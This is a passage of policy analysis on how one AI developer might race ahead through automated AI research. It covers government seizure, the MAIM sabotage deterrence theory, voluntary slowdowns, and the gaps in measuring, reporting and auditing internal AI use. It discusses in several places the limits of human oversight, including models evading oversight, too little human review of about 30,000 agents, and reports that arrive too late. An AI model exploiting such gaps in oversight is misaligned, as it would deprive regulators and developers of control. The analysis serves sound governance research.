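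The US government has several ways to intervene. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. Congress could pass a law placing AI research under state control. Seizing a company without such a law is riskier. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later. A developer working at ten times today's pace would make about a year and a half of progress in eight weeks, so a court might restore a company's rights too late to matter.

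Full automation could make it easier for a government to take over an AI company. A government that did so today would need the company's researchers, who could resign. If AI systems did all the research, officials who controlled the weights and the data centres would also control most of the workforce. They would still need to know that the system existed and to have people who understood it well enough to direct it.

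The company could resist before it reached that point. Davidson expects a company trying to keep a monopoly to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases and make the government depend on its services. It might succeed for months or years, but he thinks its growing industrial strength would give the government strong national security reasons to step in.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving the government more authority over companies like his own. It could block both the public release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026) agrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he sees "many huge problems" with such a power. He prefers it to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

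A company acting alone would probably fail to dominate a state that was paying attention. A state that directed the same company would be a much more serious threat to other countries, because it would add an army, intelligence agencies and legal authority to the company's AI, and could pool the chips of several competing companies. Government control would also give the state's own leaders the exclusive access to AI that makes a coup easier, unless courts, legislators and other officials shared control.

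### Sabotage by rival states

A rival state that expected to lose might attack the leader's AI programme before it finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

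"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may dominate everyone, and the paper compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the rival loses control of the AI, the AI may endanger everyone. Other states therefore have a strong reason to stop the attempt. They could start with spying, then covertly sabotage training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. The paper concludes that a leading state that expects this should hold back.

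Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage by rivals already deters the major powers from seeking dominance through AI, because data centres are large and hard to protect. To make this deterrence more stable, they recommend that states agree on which actions invite which responses, build data centres away from cities and find ways to check each other's projects.

Critics including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and states try to deter it by threatening to retaliate afterward. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike before the leader had done anything violent, based on a guess about how far the leader's research had progressed. It could start a war over an ordinary training run if it struck too early, but it might be too late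 if it waited for certainty.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. In the earlier example, the leader has 60% of the world's research compute and a rival has 15%. An attack that destroyed half the leader's chips would still leave it with twice as many as the rival. The rival would have to destroy three quarters of the leader's chips to draw level, and the leader could still have copies of its software elsewhere. Corrupting a training run might delay the leader by only weeks. Bombing enough data centres to do lasting damage would be an act of war against a country that probably has nuclear weapons.

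Yet even an unreliable threat can influence a leader. A government might slow down or accept inspections to avoid a modest chance of war. The danger is that the two sides judge that chance differently. Chan and colleagues also note that the prospect of a decisive lead could itself push rivals to threaten or take pre-emptive action. MAIM therefore gives us more reason to think a race would be dangerous than to think sabotage would reliably prevent anyone from winning it.

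States have less violent options too. They can withhold chip-making machines, although Sytsma's simulations suggest that such measures rarely stop a self-reinforcing lead. They can also bargain. Aschenbrenner imagines the United States offering China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence. He would make the offer once it was clear that the United States would win, but a rival with working nuclear weapons and a few months to act might not accept that it had lost.

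### A leader that slows itself down

The leader could also choose not to press its advantage. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving capabilities to work that includes alignment.

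As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The longer wait would interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. He wants it to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement or understanding.

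Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic keeps doing research with its existing models in the meantime.

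Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply again with each new model. Lifland estimated how much they would delay two of the AI Futures Project's milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock separately ran the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

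| Wait before using a new model for research | Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, so a developer that could exempt minor updates would lose less time. All the estimates also come from the family of models that had to change sharply in November, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

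In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, which he considers optimistic, and in that case the waits would total 12 weeks.

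A company that slowed down alone for even 12 weeks could lose its lead. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI, for example, OpenAI could pass it before the 12 weeks were over. Anthropic would then have given up its own chance of dominance without preventing someone else's. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

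Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, similarly told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions by companies.

Supporters of pacing disagree about how far it should go. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume research, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

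Fist and colleagues propose a conditional version. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. A leader that did this would keep its chips and best model, so it could resume quickly if the agreement failed. Spreading existing AI would also narrow the gap between the leader's capabilities and everyone else's.

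## Could outsiders tell that one actor had got there?

A government that wanted to respond to a first mover would have to establish three facts: AI does all of a company's research, the company's progress is accelerating, and no rival can do the same. Any of these can be true without the others. A company could automate all its research and then stall for lack of compute. Another could speed up because it bought more chips, without having fully automated its research. Or several companies could automate their research in the same month.

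Data from one company can show whether AI does its research and how fast that research is progressing, but not whether its rivals have done the same. To know that, outsiders need the same measurements from every serious rival, made in the same way at about the same time. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish can't be compared like this because each company measures something different.

Comparable data exist for released models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran its cyber evaluations on open-weight and closed models and found recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones. But a company on the verge of full automation would do its research with internal models, so comparing released ones might not show its lead at all.

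### Measures from inside the companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far automation has gone and how it affects progress and human oversight. Each measure has weaknesses, so the paper recommends using several together.

The most familiar measure is how well AI performs on sample research tasks. METR estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI system can complete 50% of the time. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives this length as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by spring 2026. As companies approach full automation, it should reach months, and AI should do well at choosing research ideas as well as at coding.

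Anyone can run such tests on a released model, but only the developer and those it gives access to can test an internal one. Results also depend on the success rate required. In early 2026 the best model could complete tasks no longer than 1 hour 10 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. Some test questions leak into training data, and models quickly reach the top score on others. Most of the tests cover software engineering, so an AI system could pass them all and still be poor at deciding what to study.

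A harder test is to give the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone did as well as the best experts working with AI, people would no longer be adding anything to those tasks, which is close to the definition of full automation. The experiment is expensive because it needs skilled researchers, and its results depend on who takes part and which tasks the organisers choose. Success on a task that takes an afternoon is also weak evidence that AI could carry out a year-long research programme.

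Staff numbers are easier to get, because companies keep personnel records and outsiders can make rough estimates from LinkedIn. A company that no longer needed human researchers might employ fewer of them, but the number could stay high or rise until shortly before full automation. As AI does more of the work, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go, so the people who can do them become more valuable. Companies also hire and fire for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a good funding round.

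How a company uses its compute might change sooner. As AI took over research, the company would probably devote more of its chips to running AI systems for its own staff, relative to the number serving customers. Companies track this ratio closely but keep it confidential because it reveals their resources and research methods. Outsiders can estimate a company's total spending on compute, but not how the company divides it. The internal share could also rise without further automation if customer demand fell.

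A related measure is compute's share of all research spending, which should approach 100% as AI replaces staff. If a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, compute's share is 75%. Doubling its compute to run bigger experiments would raise the share to 86%, even though AI would do no more of the research than before.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also suggests tracking how researchers spend their time, using software that classifies what is on their screens. In the early stages of automation, they should write less code and spend more time directing AI systems and checking the results. Close to full automation, checking time might fall because people could not keep up or no longer thought it worthwhile. Low checking time could therefore mean either that there is little AI work to check or that people have mostly stopped checking it.

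AI agents already do too much work for people to review closely. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November, reports on how companies use AI to build AI. According to a summary of the letter in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. If 1,000 employees spent eight hours a day just checking these agents, each employee would have 30 agents to check and 16 minutes a day for each.

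Time records would be more informative alongside a list of what AI may do without human approval, such as change important code or start a training run. If the list covered every step from choosing an idea to training the next model, no step would have to wait for approval. Companies already decide what to allow, so compiling the list would be fairly easy. It could still mislead, since a company might grant frequent exceptions or require an approval that staff give without checking the work.

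These measures concern who does the work. To see whether progress is accelerating, an observer could track how much less compute a company needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Companies hold the best data on this, and might have to train extra models to get an accurate figure. Rapid gains would show faster progress, but they could come from better training data or larger training runs instead of automated research. Efficiency can also improve while the best attainable performance stays the same.

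Early acceleration would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Software improves about 1.6-fold per quarter at today's pace, and would improve about 2.5-fold at twice that pace. If each quarterly measurement could be wrong by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, a company progressing at today's pace could get a reading anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5, so a reading of 2.5 would not prove that it had sped up. At ten times today's pace, the quarterly improvement would be about 100-fold, which is far too large to be measurement error.

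So the figures become convincing only late in the acceleration. On the accelerating path that Chan, Winter and colleagues calculated, progress is about 1.3 times as fast as today after four and a half months and 1.7 times after eight. With that much error, a single quarter's figure could not confirm either change. Several quarters' figures together would, but progress reaches ten times today's pace in about 17 months.

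Measures of automation have a similar weakness, because the last tasks matter so much. If AI did everything except set the research direction, and then took that over too, progress could speed up sharply while the share of work automated rose by only a few percentage points.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially and combine them into industry averages. This would protect trade secrets, but it would hide whether only one company had fully automated its research. If AI did 30% of the research at each of four companies and 100% at a fifth, the average would be 44%. To identify the fifth company, someone in government would have to see each company's figures separately.

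### Evidence that could separate the forecasts

CSET's workshop described four ways automation might unfold. CSET's indicators bear on them roughly as follows.

| Forecast | What happens | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next | Efficiency gains keep growing, and AI moves quickly from engineering to ideas and strategy |
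| Fizzle | AI takes over more of the research, but its discoveries are too small to keep progress accelerating | The automated share rises without a lasting rise in the pace |
| Amdahl's law | AI never manages some of the work, which limits the whole | AI keeps failing at the same kinds of task, and projects keep waiting for people |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Staff keep moving to tasks that did not exist before |

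CSET arranges research skills in a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI to reach the top rung, but CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two. It warned that there might be little evidence of progress on the hardest tasks until shortly before full automation, so it suggested watching how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

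Workshop participants also wanted better tests of "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, depend on a lot of context or involve other people. Another priority was testing whether AI can pick up new facts and skills as it works, as a new employee does. AI progress in both areas would count against the Amdahl's law forecast. A system built for AI research would also be more likely to become useful elsewhere quickly, which matters to anyone worried about the leader's power over others.

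Even good data may not settle the disagreement between people who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress. CSET gives the example of AI systems that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees a basic limit on the systems' intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software tools that developers will soon fix. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks could mean that the rest will follow, or that developers automated the easy ones first.

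Predictions would help, because they would make it harder for sceptics and believers to explain away the results. A sceptic could name a task that AI will still fail at in a year, and a believer could name an efficiency gain that companies will have reached by then. Companies would have to release the data to settle the question.

AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, discusses what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. It warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what AI can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. A benchmark that takes a year to design might be too easy by the time it is ready.

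### Signs visible from outside

A developer might keep such progress private. CSET thinks research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company.

Data-centre construction is hard to hide, but it is weak evidence that a company has automated AI research. A software-driven intelligence explosion, by definition, requires no new hardware, so a company could go through one without adding a building, while a competitor could build several to serve more customers. A data centre also looks much the same from outside whether its chips are used to serve customers or to run experiments. Data centres are more useful for estimating which companies have enough compute to exploit full automation if they reach it.

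Hiring responds slowly to automation. CSET suggests that a company that dismissed junior engineers and recruited senior scientists might expect to automate engineering soon. But if a company's AI improved quickly, its staff could have little to do long before it dismissed anyone. It might keep them to avoid attention or because it could easily afford to.

Release dates are ambiguous too. Frequent releases could mean research has sped up, or that the company has started selling smaller improvements. A long period without a release could mean the company is keeping its best model for its own research, that a training run failed, or that safety tests are taking longer. CSET thinks companies could easily disclose the gap between their internal and public models, which would remove much of this doubt.

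A sudden jump in a public model would be stronger evidence, but it would arrive late. If a company works at ten times today's pace and holds each model back for four months, then by the time it releases a model, its research has advanced as far as it would in 40 months at today's pace. A jump could also have other causes, such as a much larger training run or a new method that competitors will soon copy. That only one company had automated AI research would be unlikely if three made similar jumps within weeks of one another, and much more plausible if one jumped and the others did not follow for six months, although by then its lead might be large.

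What employees say may be the most informative sign available to outsiders. CSET rates researchers' impressions as easy to collect and especially valuable. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments under human direction. Such statements can reveal changes that no benchmark measures, but they can also reflect enthusiasm, loyalty to an employer or a view of only one team's work.

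Companies disclose some information voluntarily. OpenAI argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside companies, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI has also placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the "High" category for self-improvement, the lower of the two thresholds in its safety policy.

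Such announcements are useful but could come late. One way to reach the more demanding threshold is to sustain a fivefold speed-up for several months, so a company that waited to meet that test would announce the acceleration only after months of it. Companies can also stop publishing. They have a commercial reason to advertise moderate progress but also a reason to say less about a method that competitors could copy, so they might stop volunteering information when outsiders needed it most.

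### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, are among the few laws that explicitly cover AI that companies use internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined what both laws required as of January 2026, along with the EU's AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
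|---|---|---|---|
| Information about internal models | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | Confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | Mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required throughout a model's life |
| Who judges whether a model has changed enough to report | The company | The company | The company |
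| Independent check of what the company reports | None | None | None; relies on the company's own reporting |

The two state laws also require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers must review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether it refers to the number of users, how long they use the model or how much the company relies on the results. Both laws require public reports only when a company makes a model available to others.

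New York requires large developers to register, so officials know whom to ask, but registration does not reveal what systems a company has. California has no register. Unlike New York's law, though, California's protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks if they report concerns. Such an employee could be the first to warn officials, but would have to recognise that something was wrong and accept the risk to their career.

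The EU's position is less clear. Its code requires a company to report in detail on a model's abilities when it places the model on the market. Building the model into a working internal system might count as placing it on the market, but nobody has tested this reading. CSET adds that the AI Act may not cover systems used only outside the EU, which could include most of the systems an American developer uses for research.

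All these rules concern catastrophic risks and incidents, and none requires a company to report what share of its research AI performs or how fast its models are improving. A company that fully automated its research without an incident could send regulators accurate risk summaries every quarter without telling them that it had become the first to do so. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues found that mandatory reporting still either covered internal AI research inadequately or did not specify which indicators companies had to report.

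They recommend that companies send governments and outside auditors standard reports on efficiency gains and the share of research contributions that come from AI. Companies would also report how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would allow better estimates of r (the returns to research effort). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a similar proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

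Some participants in CSET's workshop who had government experience feared that strict rules could backfire. Companies had been willing to share information informally, and a legal duty might lead them to send everything through their lawyers. A law could also keep requiring the wrong measurements for years after the research had changed. One compromise would give governments detailed information and the public a general summary, and let officials update the list of indicators.

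### Outside auditors

Auditors could check what companies report. Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), but access alone is not enough to verify those reports.

An audit of a company's safety procedures may not measure how much of its research AI does. To establish that only one company had fully automated AI research, auditors would need to run the same tests on each company's best internal model at about the same time, and someone would need permission to compare the results. They would also need access to foreign developers. CSET suggests that the United States and its allies consider gathering intelligence on foreign companies that do not cooperate.

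*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies could pay outside organisations to collect the data by a standard method. That would make the figures easier to compare and reduce the risk that a company understates its automation for fear of government intervention. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. An inspector with similar access to an AI company would not have to wait for the company's next report.

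Evaluators may also see more than they can publish. When METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Officials trying to judge whether only one company had fully automated AI research would need such evidence as well as the evaluators' conclusions.

### Reports that arrive too late

Reporting rules that seem prompt today would be slow during an intelligence explosion. If research ran at ten times today's pace, each quarterly report would cover as much progress as we now make in two and a half years.

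| Requirement | Time allowed | Progress in that time at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident (New York) | 72 hours | 1 month |
| Report an incident (California) | 15 days | 5 months |
| Publish changes to a safety framework (both states) | 30 days | 10 months |
| Summarise risks from internal use (both states) | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Review the safety framework (both states) | 1 year | 10 years |
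| Renew registration (New York) | 2 years | 20 years |

The first report to cover the acceleration would span less progress than later ones, because the pace would still be rising. On the path that Chan, Winter and colleagues calculated, the three months before the pace reaches ten times today's would contain about 16 months of progress at today's rate. If the company then took a month to write its report, it would make another ten months of progress before officials read it.

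Officials would need a report about every nine days to see as much detail as a quarterly report gives today. Companies could automate most of the measurements, but officials would still have to interpret them and decide what to do. Companies could instead be required to report when a set threshold is crossed, such as efficiency doubling within a month. Officials would then learn of the change sooner, provided that the company measured continuously and could not decide for itself whether the change was important enough to report.

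A rival might fully automate its research before the leader's next report is due. Suppose the leader does so the day after filing a quarterly report, and its closest rival follows two months later. A month after that, both companies file reports showing full automation. Unless the reports include dates, officials would not learn that the leader had been alone for two months. At ten times today's pace, it could have made 20 months of progress in that time.
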